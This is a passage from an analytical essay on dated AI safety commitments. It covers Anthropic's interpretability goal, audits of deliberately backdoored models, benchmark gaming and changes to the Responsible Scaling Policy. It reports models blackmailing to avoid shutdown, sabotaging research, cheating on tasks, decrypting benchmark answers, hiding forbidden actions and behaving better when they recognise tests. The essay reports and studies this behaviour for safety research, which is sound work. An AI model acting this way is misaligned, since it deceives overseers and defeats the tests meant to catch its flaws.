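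Amodei openly acknowledged how much remained to be done. He thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million is at most 3% of them. He also bet "strongly" that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. That is hard to distinguish from the 2027 goal of reliably detecting most problems, yet the goal comes at least two years earlier. So the 2027 date was probably an ambition that he thought Anthropic might well miss. The essay gives no probability of meeting the goal, and the quotation marks around it make it look more precise than it is.

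### How the methods changed

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had also invested heavily in sparse autoencoders. Around the time Amodei was writing, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that the method had done badly in a practical test. They trained detectors to spot harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests disguised by a jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's safeguards), and tested them on jailbreaks not used in training.

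The baseline was a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers inside the model at one point and learns the weights from labelled examples. The probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar jailbreaks. A detector using a single feature from a sparse autoencoder could not fit even its training examples. One using about 20 features could, but did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. Giving the autoencoder extra training on chat data closed only about half the gap.

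Smith and colleagues acknowledged that one task proves little, but other results agreed with theirs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found that simple methods did about as well as sparse autoencoders at several tasks where the autoencoders had looked promising, such as spotting poor-quality data. Two of the five authors also worked on the DeepMind tests, so the confirmation was not entirely independent.

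A later experiment, reported in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), suggests why problems like these can be hard to notice. Researchers tested four leading designs on artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the designs explained about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the features. A team that had promised to explain 70% of the variation by some date could have kept its promise while missing more than 90% of the features.

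DeepMind's team moved most of its effort away from sparse autoencoders, though it still thought them useful for exploring mysterious failures. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described the team's broader shift from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working directly on safety problems and measuring progress by experiment. The team said it had learned little in the first six months about whether sparse autoencoders could do what it hoped, partly because it had measured how well they rebuilt a model's activity instead of whether they helped with a task.

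The team now tries to get a good signal within two weeks on whether a new direction is working, and drops the direction if it doesn't get one. It doesn't know what, if anything, it will find in that time, but it can still set a deadline for deciding whether to continue, even though this kind of research is supposed to be too exploratory for deadlines.

The post's main example of useful interpretability comes from Anthropic. When the company ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour fell to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests. Researchers found a direction in its internal activity associated with that recognition, and when they subtracted it, misbehaviour rose to about 8%. They succeeded in exposing a problem that ordinary tests had hidden, without anything like a complete map of the model. Sparse autoencoders did no better than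 the simpler method here either.

Researchers keep developing newer tools. In 2026 Anthropic's researchers introduced the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. By October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) had described a version in *Circuits Updates* that found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, mostly because it ignored some noisy data. A detailed plan from April 2025 would not have included either tool. It would probably have included a lot of work on sparse autoencoders, and by the end of 2025 a sensible team might have wanted to depart from the plan.

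The first two steps of the argument describe interpretability's methods fairly well. Promising to finish a particular technique by 2027 would have been a mistake. But Amodei's goal didn't specify a technique, so a developer could have replaced every tool and still kept the goal.

### Where the goal stands

"By 2027" could mean before the year begins or before it ends. In early December 2026, Anthropic had about four weeks left on the first reading and had almost certainly missed the target. On the second reading it had nearly thirteen months, but success still looked unlikely.

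Anthropic now uses interpretability much more than it did. In October it reported that all its recent system cards, the documents describing how it tested each model, included evidence from interpretability. This is the company's own summary, and the roadmap goal it was reporting on was much less demanding than Amodei's. That goal was for interpretability to add something meaningful to behavioural tests, which a method could do in every assessment while still missing most of the problems.

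Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed direction over the past year, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026). It used to focus mainly on fully understanding how models work by breaking them into parts, but has moved towards research likely to help safety work immediately or in 6 to 18 months. If the longer-term research starts now, it would begin to help between June 2027 and June 2028, so some of it would arrive too late even on the generous reading of Amodei's date.

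One reason for the change is that reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a weaker check, as Pachocki also reported at OpenAI. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Lindsey concludes that it is now more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect the model's internal activity. This urgency is some evidence that the team cannot yet detect most problems reliably.

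Another reason is a series of incidents, including attacks by AI models on real computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic's team now helps work out why these incidents happened. This work is valuable, but it starts after somebody has noticed a problem, so success is weak evidence that interpretability can find problems nobody has noticed.

The 2027 goal of detecting problems is a practical one, and Anthropic may reach it sooner by no longer trying to understand everything in a model. But the change in priorities also makes its progress harder to measure, because the share of a model that researchers have mapped is no longer a good guide to what they can detect.

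### Whether anyone could grade it

To know whether a method detects most of a model's problems, you need to know how many problems the model has, and nobody does. If auditors find 40 problems, those may be nearly all of the model's problems or only a tenth of them.

Researchers can partly get around this by planting the problems themselves. Amodei's essay mentions an early exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several others tried to identify it. More than one succeeded, some making good use of interpretability tools. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment of this type.

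The researchers started with Llama 3.3 70B, a model anyone can download, and trained copies of it to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a particular country. Some copies learned from example conversations and others from invented documents describing the behaviour. The models often confessed when asked, so they also trained the models not to. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of discouraging confession gave 56 models.

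The auditor was another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the suspect model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. After a fixed amount of work it made ten guesses, and succeeded if any matched the planted behaviour. It audited each model 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of 896 audits per set.

| What the auditor had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
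| Many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that made the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many replies begun for the model to finish | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Internal steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all used a helper model to write a wide range of prompts, and none of them examined the suspect model's internals. The tools that did examine internals raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but made almost no difference on models trained on example conversations. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any group, and the auditor did worse when it could steer the model towards honesty than when it had no extra tool.

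Some tools produced useful evidence that the auditor failed to use. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the auditor might call a tool too rarely, lose the evidence among irrelevant output, or see the evidence and not draw the right conclusion. A stronger auditor than Haiku 4.5, which is a small model, might therefore do better with the same tools. Anthropic may also have better internal tools than the ones in this experiment. Even so, the best methods did not use interpretability, even on models with known, planted flaws, and that is a bad sign for the 2027 goal.

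The score also depends heavily on which flaws the researchers choose. With chat alone, the auditor identified a planted behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts (94%), but excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64 (27%). A developer free to pick the flaws could largely determine its own score. The 896 audits also cover only 14 behaviours, so they are much stronger evidence about the 56 models tested than about any other behaviour.

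The success rate probably overstates the auditors' ability, for two reasons. The auditors knew there was something to find, so the rate doesn't account for false alarms, and a method that finds 90% of real problems but also flags every sound model would be hard to call reliable. The researchers had also developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models.

### What 17 out of 20 would show

Suppose Anthropic asked an outside group to plant a different flaw in each of 20 copies of its newest model, and its auditors found 17 of them. That is 85%, which sounds like "most". If the flaws are a random sample from a larger set and each is an independent trial, the exact 95% interval for the detection rate runs from about 62% to 97%. The auditors would find 17 or more only about one time in forty if the true rate were 62%, and 17 or fewer about as rarely if it were 97%.

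If "most" means more than half, a test with 20 flaws can settle the question. Finding 15 would be enough, though 14 would not, because a method that detects exactly half of such flaws would find 15 or more only about 2% of the time. If "reliably" means 80% or better, finding 17 of 20 leaves the question open. Finding 170 of 200 would narrow the interval to roughly 79–90%, which still includes rates just below 80%.

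More planted flaws make the estimate more precise, but only for the kinds of flaws people think to plant. Suppose the same auditors find six problems in the original model that nobody planted. If they detect natural problems at the same 85% rate as planted ones, there are about seven in total (6 ÷ 0.85) and they have missed one. If natural problems are subtler and the auditors detect only a fifth of them, there are about 30 and they have missed 24, but their report would list the same six problems in both cases.

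Comparing two separate audits gives another estimate of the share of problems found, by the method ecologists use to count fish. If one team finds 12 natural problems, another finds 10, and six appear on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20. Together the teams have found 16 of these, or 80%. But this assumes that each team's chance of finding a problem doesn't depend on whether the other team found it, and two teams would miss the same problems if a model hid its worst tendencies. If the model has ten more problems that neither team's tools can detect, the true share is 16 out of 30, or 53%, and the overlap between the lists wouldn't reveal them.

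Anthropic's 2027 interpretability goal cannot be graded as Amodei worded it. A narrower goal could be graded, such as detecting at least 15 of 20 flaws that outsiders choose, plant in copies of a model and keep secret, with no more than two false alarms on 20 copies without planted flaws. A developer could honestly set a date for attempting the test, and could honestly aim to pass by then if it published its odds of passing.

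### How far the argument reaches

The argument's first step is sound for results that require a discovery, because a developer that doesn't know what tasks remain can't add up how long they will take. The second step is too broad, because some parts of alignment are more settled than others.

Some alignment failures, including deception, jailbreaks and flattery, already have public tests. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (August 2026) reports that AI agents found fixes for ten such failures, but says that measuring the success of alignment research is still "enormously challenging". The agents proposed ways to train a model, tried them and kept those that improved its scores without much loss of general ability. The best fixes also worked on a test the agents had not used and on larger models. Twenty-eight experienced human researchers, given up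 to eight hours each, did worse than the agents.

For failures like these, a developer has a repeatable method and a measure of success, and after ten attempts it also has results on which to base an estimate. It could then give an honest date for cutting a particular failure by a particular amount. The lower score might not mean a safer model, but that depends on the quality of the test and doesn't make the date less honest.

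In the technical report on this work, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) distinguish these failures from problems that are hard to supervise, such as overseeing systems whose work people can't judge and getting a model to reveal what it knows. The argument holds for hard-to-supervise problems because nobody has a measure that would show success, so nobody can say when success will come. Detecting most of the problems in a frontier model belongs largely in this group, although detecting deliberately planted flaws does not.

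None of this gives a developer a reason to withhold reporting dates. Smith and colleagues published their negative results without solving anything, and those results were useful because the field was unsettled and other teams were still deciding whether to invest in the same method. Amodei made a similar distinction. He opposed laws requiring companies to run interpretability checks, since it was "not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". But he supported requiring them to disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release.

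A developer can also honestly promise staff and money while the science is unsettled, as long as it doesn't tie them to one method. Smith and colleagues speculated that the field had put too much into sparse autoencoders. If they were right, a company that had promised in 2024 to spend a fixed amount on that method for three years would have had to break its word or waste some of the money. A promise to fund interpretability as a whole would have left its researchers free to switch methods, and a developer can make that promise without knowing which method will work.

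## Safety benchmarks as targets

The other argument for undated pledges is that outsiders need some measure to check a promise, and people will game the measure. Safety researchers already have hundreds of benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for scoring and comparing AI models, so there is evidence on what happens when developers try to raise their models' scores.

This is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about monetary policy that a statistical pattern is likely to break down when people start using it for control. The better-known version, about measures that become targets, is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's paraphrase. Neither version explains why the measure fails, and the reason affects what a developer can do about it.

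### How a measure stops working

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, and only one of them requires anybody to have bad motives.

A score can mislead simply because somebody picked the best one. Suppose a team tries 100 ways of making a model safer, and both the true effects and the measurement errors have a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the best-looking method will show a gain of about 7 points, half of it luck. This problem is fairly mild, because the winner is still better than most and the team can learn how much better by testing it again on new cases.

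*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that choosing the methods with the highest scores does little harm if errors in the scores follow a normal distribution. But if huge errors are more common than huge real gains, the methods at the very top can be worse than those slightly below them. For example, a bug in the grading software might occasionally give full marks to a useless method, and the top of the ranking would then consist mostly of useless methods.

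A measure can also become unreliable outside the range in which people checked it. For example, a low rate of misbehaviour in tests is decent evidence about a model that can't distinguish tests from real use, but the evidence is much weaker once a model can make that distinction.

Acting on a measure may break its link to the goal even if everyone is honest. For example, a teacher who drills exam technique raises marks without teaching more of the subject. People may also exploit the measure on purpose. In a story that may not be true, British officials in India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras.

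### Measured and unmeasured work

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, give a more precise version of the worry. In their model, a worker divides her effort between a task her employer can measure and one he can't. She will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how she divides it, so even a tiny bonus that rises with the measured result moves all her effort to the measured task. If her work is worthless when she neglects the unmeasured task, the employer does best to pay no bonus.

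Suppose a safety researcher has ten hours a week to split between lowering a model's failure rate on a benchmark (task A) and looking for failures that no benchmark covers (task B). Let the value of her work be √(A × B), where A and B are the hours she spends on each task. On a fixed wage, she does what her employer would like and spends five hours on each, so the value is √(5 × 5) = 5. With a bonus for A alone, she spends all ten hours on it, and the value falls to √(10 × 0) = 0.

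The collapse is total because she has no preference between the tasks. A researcher who cares about B would probably move only some of her hours to A, which lowers the value much less. Seven hours on A and three on B still give a value of 4.6, and nine and one give 3. A bonus can even help if she was neglecting A. If she would otherwise have spent one hour on A and nine on B, moving two hours to A raises the value from 3 to 4.6.

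The objection to targets depends on what developers would do without them. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a fixed wage works because the worker is willing to put in the hours and follow her employer's wishes. A developer under commercial pressure may not do the same for the public.

Contracts for commercial buildings often reward finishing on time, but contracts for remodelling a home rarely do, although delays are common and very disruptive. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that commercial buyers are better able to specify and check quality, so the builder can't easily save time by doing worse work. By this reasoning, a deadline for safety research is fairly safe when someone can check the quality of the result, but risky when people can check only whether the deadline was met.

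### What safety benchmarks measure

The example assumes that a better benchmark score makes the model at least somewhat safer. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the scores measure anything beyond how capable a model is.

The researchers calculated a single capability score for each of 26 chat models from its results on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading. These scores captured about 71% of the variation in the results. The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the rankings agreed. In the table below, a higher safety score always means a safer model, so a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

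| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that graders prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists tricks for getting round safeguards | −31.4% |
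| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked general capability. With only 26 models, the middling correlations are very rough. A measured correlation of 40% is compatible with anything from about zero to nearly 70%. This uncertainty doesn't matter much for the highest correlations. The models are also old, so the individual figures may not hold for current ones.

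A developer that had promised in 2024 to raise its TruthfulQA score by ten points within a year could probably have kept the promise by releasing its next, larger model. The promise would have presented something the developer was going to do anyway as safety progress. The same promise about sycophancy would have meant more, because that score got worse as models became more capable. Before setting a dated target, a developer can check how the score changes with capability, then promise an improvement beyond what greater capability alone would bring.

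Ren and colleagues also give an example of misuse. The BBQ benchmark includes ambiguous questions, which test whether a model falls back on stereotypes, and unambiguous ones for comparison. Results on the unambiguous questions correlated 76.8% with capability, yet Google DeepMind reported them as a safety result. This may have been a mistake, but Ren and colleagues point out that companies get good publicity from such results and researchers can get grants.

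More recent benchmarks have other weaknesses. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 of them by hand and treat their counts as indicative:

- 170 (81%) tested only for risks that people had already identified, using preset triggers.
- 186 (89%) used a fixed set of data.
- 166 (79%) relied mainly or only on pass or fail results.
- 143 (68%) tested single exchanges with a model, not longer interactions.

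Fixed data makes a benchmark easy to game, because a developer can train on the questions or close copies of them, sometimes without meaning to. Pass-or-fail scoring lets a developer improve the score by fixing the easiest failures. If a model fails 100 cases, of which 95 are mild and five could kill someone, the developer can halve the model's failure rate without fixing any of the five. Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels.

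The review shows that many benchmarks would make poor targets, but not that developers routinely cheat on them. The best direct evidence of what happens when a team aims at a safety test comes from an experiment at Anthropic.

### Training on cases like the test

In 2025 Anthropic reported that AI models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe how the company tried to fix this. They found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across three such scenarios, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

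The researchers first generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on about 10,000 responses in which it did not misbehave. This lowered the rate of misbehavior only to 15%. They then had the model write responses that discussed its reasons for behaving well, and training on these lowered the rate to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this data, the rate fell to about 1%.

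Training on dilemmas like those in the test almost solved the problem, as measured by that test. But it did not reduce misbehaviour in Anthropic's separate automated audits, which covered many other situations. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

In another dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the AI for advice, so the AI itself isn't in a tempting situation. Training on this dataset matched the improvement on the test with about a twenty-eighth as much data, and the resulting model did best on overall misbehaviour in the audits. If Anthropic had promised to get the rate below 5% by June, it could have kept the promise with either dataset, and outsiders could not have told from the score alone which one it had used.

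The results come from one company's models, tests and audits, and the audits can miss problems. Kutasov and colleagues still think it sensible to train directly on a narrow problem, such as one particular jailbreak. But when a test is meant to represent a much broader failure, a developer that trains on it improves the score and the test is no longer useful. The successful dataset suggests that a team would do better to keep such a test out of training and use it to check whether training on something quite different has worked.

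### Models that recognise tests

The Anthropic team knew what it was training on. A model can also distort a score without anyone at the company intending it, if it detects a test and changes its behaviour in response.

Current models can often recognise a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models records of tests and of real use, and asked which was which. Given one of each, a model would rate the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among each company's models, the newest did best. A model that can recognise tests might still behave the same way in them as in real use.

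Evidence on behaviour is more mixed. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation made it act covertly more often, while adding thoughts about being tested made it do so less. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, studied smaller open models and found that those better at detecting tests also tended to be less resistant to changes in how a request was framed. This was the only robust link among their measures of awareness, which were otherwise weakly related. But a change in behaviour need not be an attempt to pass a test. Telling 35 models that a grader would assess the answer cut their average compliance with harmful requests from 18.0% to 13.2%, but telling them that the situation was real cut it slightly more, to 12.2%,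 which looks more like general caution.

OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose raised its success rate substantially, and giving it a false purpose lowered that rate. A developer that had promised a higher score could therefore get one by making the purpose of its test more obvious, without improving anything for users.

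A small experiment with one of Anthropic's newest models fits this pattern. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The line mentions a test but also hints at the test's purpose, so it may have worked for the reason Hsu and Arnesen found. The experiment took a couple of days, the chart covers a single environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

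Models that recognise a benchmark may also use that knowledge to find the answers. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model worked out which public benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers.

Models' ability to recognize tests is a particular problem for dated promises, because the models change before the date arrives. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. A developer could choose a sound test in January and find by December that its new model recognizes it as a test.

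Claude Haiku 4.5 is one of two released models that Anthropic trained on dilemmas resembling its test. In an extract from the model's system card quoted by the blogger Willison (2025), Anthropic declined to publish full results for a set of scenarios involving blackmail, murder and framing someone, because the model had clearly recognised all three as tests. If Anthropic had promised to reach a certain score by a set date, it might have kept the promise with a score that it had good reason to think meant little.

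### Hidden tests, outside graders and several measures

Critics reply that these are reasons for better measures, and they suggest several. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) discusses most of them as general tools, along with their drawbacks. In AI safety, it matters a great deal whether the developer or the model is distorting the score, because a remedy for one may not stop the other.

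Hidden or rotating tests stop a developer from training on the exact questions, but they don't stop a model from recognising the style of a test. Manheim notes that secrecy also becomes less effective over time, because people infer from the results what the graders are looking for, just as pupils learn what kinds of questions come up in exams. A developer that runs the model on its own servers could also find the questions in its logs.

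Rotating test cases also requires a large supply of them. Suppose a developer promises to cut a failure rate from 20% to 15%, and graders use new random cases each round. With 100 cases per round, chance alone can easily move the difference between two rounds by ten percentage points, so nobody could tell whether the developer had succeeded. For an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, the graders would need about 900 cases per round. They would need fewer if they reused the same cases, but then the developer could train on them.

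Outside graders are a remedy when a company picks its own test or marks its own work, as OpenAI did with its research intern. They can also choose the test, or decide how much each part counts, after the developer has finished. Manheim warns that this delays feedback, can seem unfair, and gives graders discretion they may abuse. Graders who depend on the developer for access or fees also have a reason to be lenient.

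Outsiders may be worse placed than developers to stop a model gaming its tests, because the most realistic tests draw on records of real use, which the developer holds and usually can't share freely. Hsu and Arnesen could compare tests with production because they work at OpenAI. As a reasonable compromise, outsiders could choose a random sample of real tasks, with private details removed, and the developer could run them under supervision. This would take staff time and sacrifice some privacy, and the developer could still influence which records are available. Developers should also publish the gap between behaviour in tests and in real use. In its latest audits, Anthropic judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026)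 complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed.

Using several measures makes it harder to neglect every task but one. In the ten-hour example, even a crude measure of task B would give the researcher some reason to work on it. But measures that share a weakness fail together, so ten tests that a model can recognise as tests may be little better than one. Ten scores also give a developer more chances of a lucky result. If nothing has changed and each score independently has a 5% chance of seeming to improve, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will. The developer should therefore say in advance which scores count, and publish all of them.

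The employer in this example could make two other changes. It could pay the bonus only for the first five hours on A, which leaves the researcher willing to spend the other five on B and keeps the value at 5. This works only if the employer knows roughly where to set the limit, since a limit of eight hours would give a value of 4. Alternatively, the employer could give A to one researcher and B to another, and pay a bonus only to the first. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend dividing jobs this way. The risk for a safety team is that management comes to favour the group whose results it can measure.

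### Promising work instead of scores

Critics can also ask for promises about staff, experiments and publication instead of scores. The economic argument against metrics supports this. A fixed wage is a commitment to inputs, because the employer pays for the hours regardless of the results. In the example, a developer that guarantees ten hours of safety research and lets the researcher divide them gets the full value of 5.

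Holmstrom and Milgrom add that an employer should restrict outside activities most tightly when it can't measure performance in the main job. A salesperson on commission can have more freedom to run errands in working hours than an official on a fixed wage, because the salesperson loses commission by not working. By the same reasoning, a developer that refuses to be judged on safety scores should accept stricter limits on moving its safety researchers to product work.

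People can also game these promises. A company that has promised 20 safety researchers could count 20 people who each spend a quarter of their time on safety, which amounts to five full-time staff. It could also relabel people who test ordinary products as safety researchers, much as OpenAI broadened what its computing pledge covered. Counting full-time equivalents on named projects would prevent the simplest tricks, but someone outside the company would have to check the records, and the count still wouldn't measure how good the researchers were.

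Paper counts are worse targets. The EA Forum's entry on Goodhart's law describes a hypothetical university that promotes people for publishing, where a researcher splits one paper into three incomplete ones. A safety team with a quota could do the same. The team would do better to promise a particular experiment, with the models, minimum number of cases and publication date fixed beforehand, so that it can't keep the promise by running something too small to find anything. This makes the team less flexible, and it may learn halfway through that a different experiment would be more useful. It should be able to switch if it publishes its reasons.

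Padding wastes money and makes a company look more serious about safety than it is. A gamed safety score is more dangerous because a developer may decide to release a model based on a good score, whereas having its safety team publish three papers instead of one is unlikely to influence that decision.

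## Anthropic's promises tied to capability levels, 2023 to 2026

A developer that can't say when its safety research will succeed can still promise to hold back its models until it does, however long that takes. In September 2023 Anthropic became the first major AI company to publish a policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement to the British government, Anthropic called its commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026.

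### How the safety levels worked

Anthropic based its AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely on the biosafety levels that the US government uses for work with dangerous pathogens. Each level paired a set of abilities with the safeguards that a model with those abilities would need. In the 2023 policy, Anthropic set them out roughly as follows:

| Level | What the model can do | What Anthropic must have in place |
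|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could cause a catastrophe (a chess program, for example) | Nothing |
| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, such as unreliable information about biological weapons | Protection against opportunistic thieves, and training to refuse harmful requests |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows a low-level ability to act autonomously | Security that criminals and other non-state attackers are unlikely to beat, and safeguards that expert testers cannot get round |
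| ASL-4 | To be defined before Anthropic trains an ASL-3 model | Not yet specified |

The company classified Claude 2, its best model at the time, as ASL-2. It planned to test for ASL-3 abilities whenever a model's effective compute had grown fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computing power it would have taken to build the model without any improvement in training methods, so it rises with better methods as well as more chips.

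Anthropic aimed for its tests to trigger a warning while a model was still a factor of six below the danger level. A model that narrowly avoided triggering the warning could then grow fourfold before the next test and still be a factor of 1.5 (6 ÷ 4) below that level. If a model triggered the warning before the next level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training.

Anthropic knew that this could delay its business until the necessary research was done. It wrote that meeting the higher levels might take research breakthroughs, and promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023) advised other developers to make sure their staff expected that missing the policy's deadlines would affect the company's ability to train models and ship products on time.

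### The promise to define ASL-4

Anthropic did not define ASL-4 in 2023 because it thought any definition written then would soon be out of date. It promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". Elsewhere in the policy, it committed more specifically to define the ASL-4 capabilities, and develop tests for warning signs that a model was getting close to them, before training its first ASL-3 model. At the summit, Amodei listed a rigorous definition of ASL-4 among the requirements for reaching ASL-3.

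This was an output commitment triggered by an event. Anthropic could keep it by writing a definition and building some tests, without making anything safe. It warned, though, that the tests might be difficult because a misaligned model could hide its capabilities.

Anthropic changed the promise in two steps. In October 2024 it redefined ASLs as sets of safeguards, separate from the capability thresholds that trigger them. It also replaced its tests specified in advance with a requirement to argue, from the best evidence available at the time, that a model was well below each threshold. On March 31, 2025, it dropped the promise to define the next level's tests in advance. It explained in its change log that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", and promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

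Less than two months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and applied ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published the same day, reported that the current policy did not publicly define ASL-4. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and referred to the October 2024 revision. After publication, Anthropic added that its policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the promise had also covered warning-sign tests, which were still missing.

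Obsolete also reported that Anthropic's main page of past versions did not mention the dropped promise, although a linked document showing the edits did. The spokesperson denied that Anthropic could change its commitments at any time. The board had to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside panel with no financial stake in the company.

Anthropic had done part of what it promised. It had described the next biological threshold, for example, as the ability to raise a team with the skills of new PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class state weapons programme. But the March version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) left the safeguards for that threshold to "a future update", and in February 2026 Anthropic still called its higher levels "largely undefined".

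Anthropic withdrew the promise before it fell due, so strictly speaking it did not break it. Its reason is only partly convincing. A model may well become dangerous in biology long before it can transform AI research, so models need not reach the thresholds at the same time. But Anthropic could have promised warning-sign tests for each threshold separately.

The case is awkward for critics who think that companies can safely be asked for defined pieces of work. Anthropic dropped the promise even though writing the definition was largely within its control. The defenders have a better argument about the tests, because good ones were harder to build, but a provisional set with its faults described would have been more useful to outsiders than none.

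### Evaluations every three months

The 2023 policy also required Anthropic to evaluate its models every three months, in addition to the tests triggered by fourfold growth, to catch gains from better tools and from fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Anthropic missed this deadline by three days in 2024 and later lengthened the interval to six months. In its change log, it gave a broader reason than the missed deadline, saying that the three-month schedule had led teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of thorough ones and of better methods.

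Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this, since it is easier to check whether a round of tests finished on time than whether the tests were good. In the same review, Anthropic found that some tests had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one area, it had not designed the tests explicitly to establish the sixfold safety margin.

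Doubling the interval probably did little harm by itself. In 2025 Anthropic informally estimated that improvements made after a model's main training were equivalent to a threefold increase in effective compute per year. At that rate, a model's effective compute grows by a factor of about 1.3 in three months (the fourth root of 3) and about 1.7 in six (the square root of 3). Both are far below the fourfold growth that required a new test regardless of the interval. However, this reasoning relies on the safety margin, and Anthropic had just admitted that it could not yet estimate that margin with confidence.

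Three months was a poor choice, as the defenders of undated research argue, but the episode is weak evidence for having no interval. Because Anthropic had to check whether it had followed its own policy, it published faults in its tests that outsiders could not have discovered. It could also have kept a quick check every three months and done the thorough one every six. The later policy includes lighter preliminary assessments, but they have no fixed date.

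### Karnofsky's theory of forcing functions

In version 3.0 of the policy, released in February 2026, Anthropic replaced the commitment to pause with dated public goals and regular risk reports. Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite. He had worked with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, and he joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. On the day of the change, he published a long personal explanation.

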